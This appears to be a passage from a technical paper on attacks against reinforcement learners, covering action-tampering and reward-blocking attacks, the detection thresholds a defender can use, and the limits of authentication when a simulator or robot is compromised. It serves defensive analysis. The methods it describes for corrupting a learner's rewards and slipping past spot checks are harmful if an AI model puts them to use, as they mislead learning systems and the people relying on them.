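A defender who can verify only a few steps should choose them carefully, because random sampling takes thousands of checks when false steps are rare. The mixed attack changes every action that departs from the target, so the defender could expose it with one test, by having an agent choose an action it has almost stopped using and comparing that choice with the action executed.

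The attacker could let some departures through to avoid detection, but not many. In the three-state game, the always-defect target stays stable only if the attacker catches at least about 82 percent of departures in s₁. If the attacker picks at random which departures to let through, the chance that five tests in s₁ all get through is at most about 0.02 percent.

An attacker can also block messages even when they are authenticated. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. If the attacker blocks every 1 and the learner skips steps without a reward, the learner receives only zeros and estimates the action's value as 0. Encryption would help by hiding which messages carry high rewards, and the defender can treat missing rewards as a warning.

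None of this helps if the attacker controls one end of the channel. An untrusted simulator can attach valid codes to false rewards, and a compromised robot can report that it carried out an action when it did something else. The defender then needs independent evidence of what happened, such as a separate sensor.
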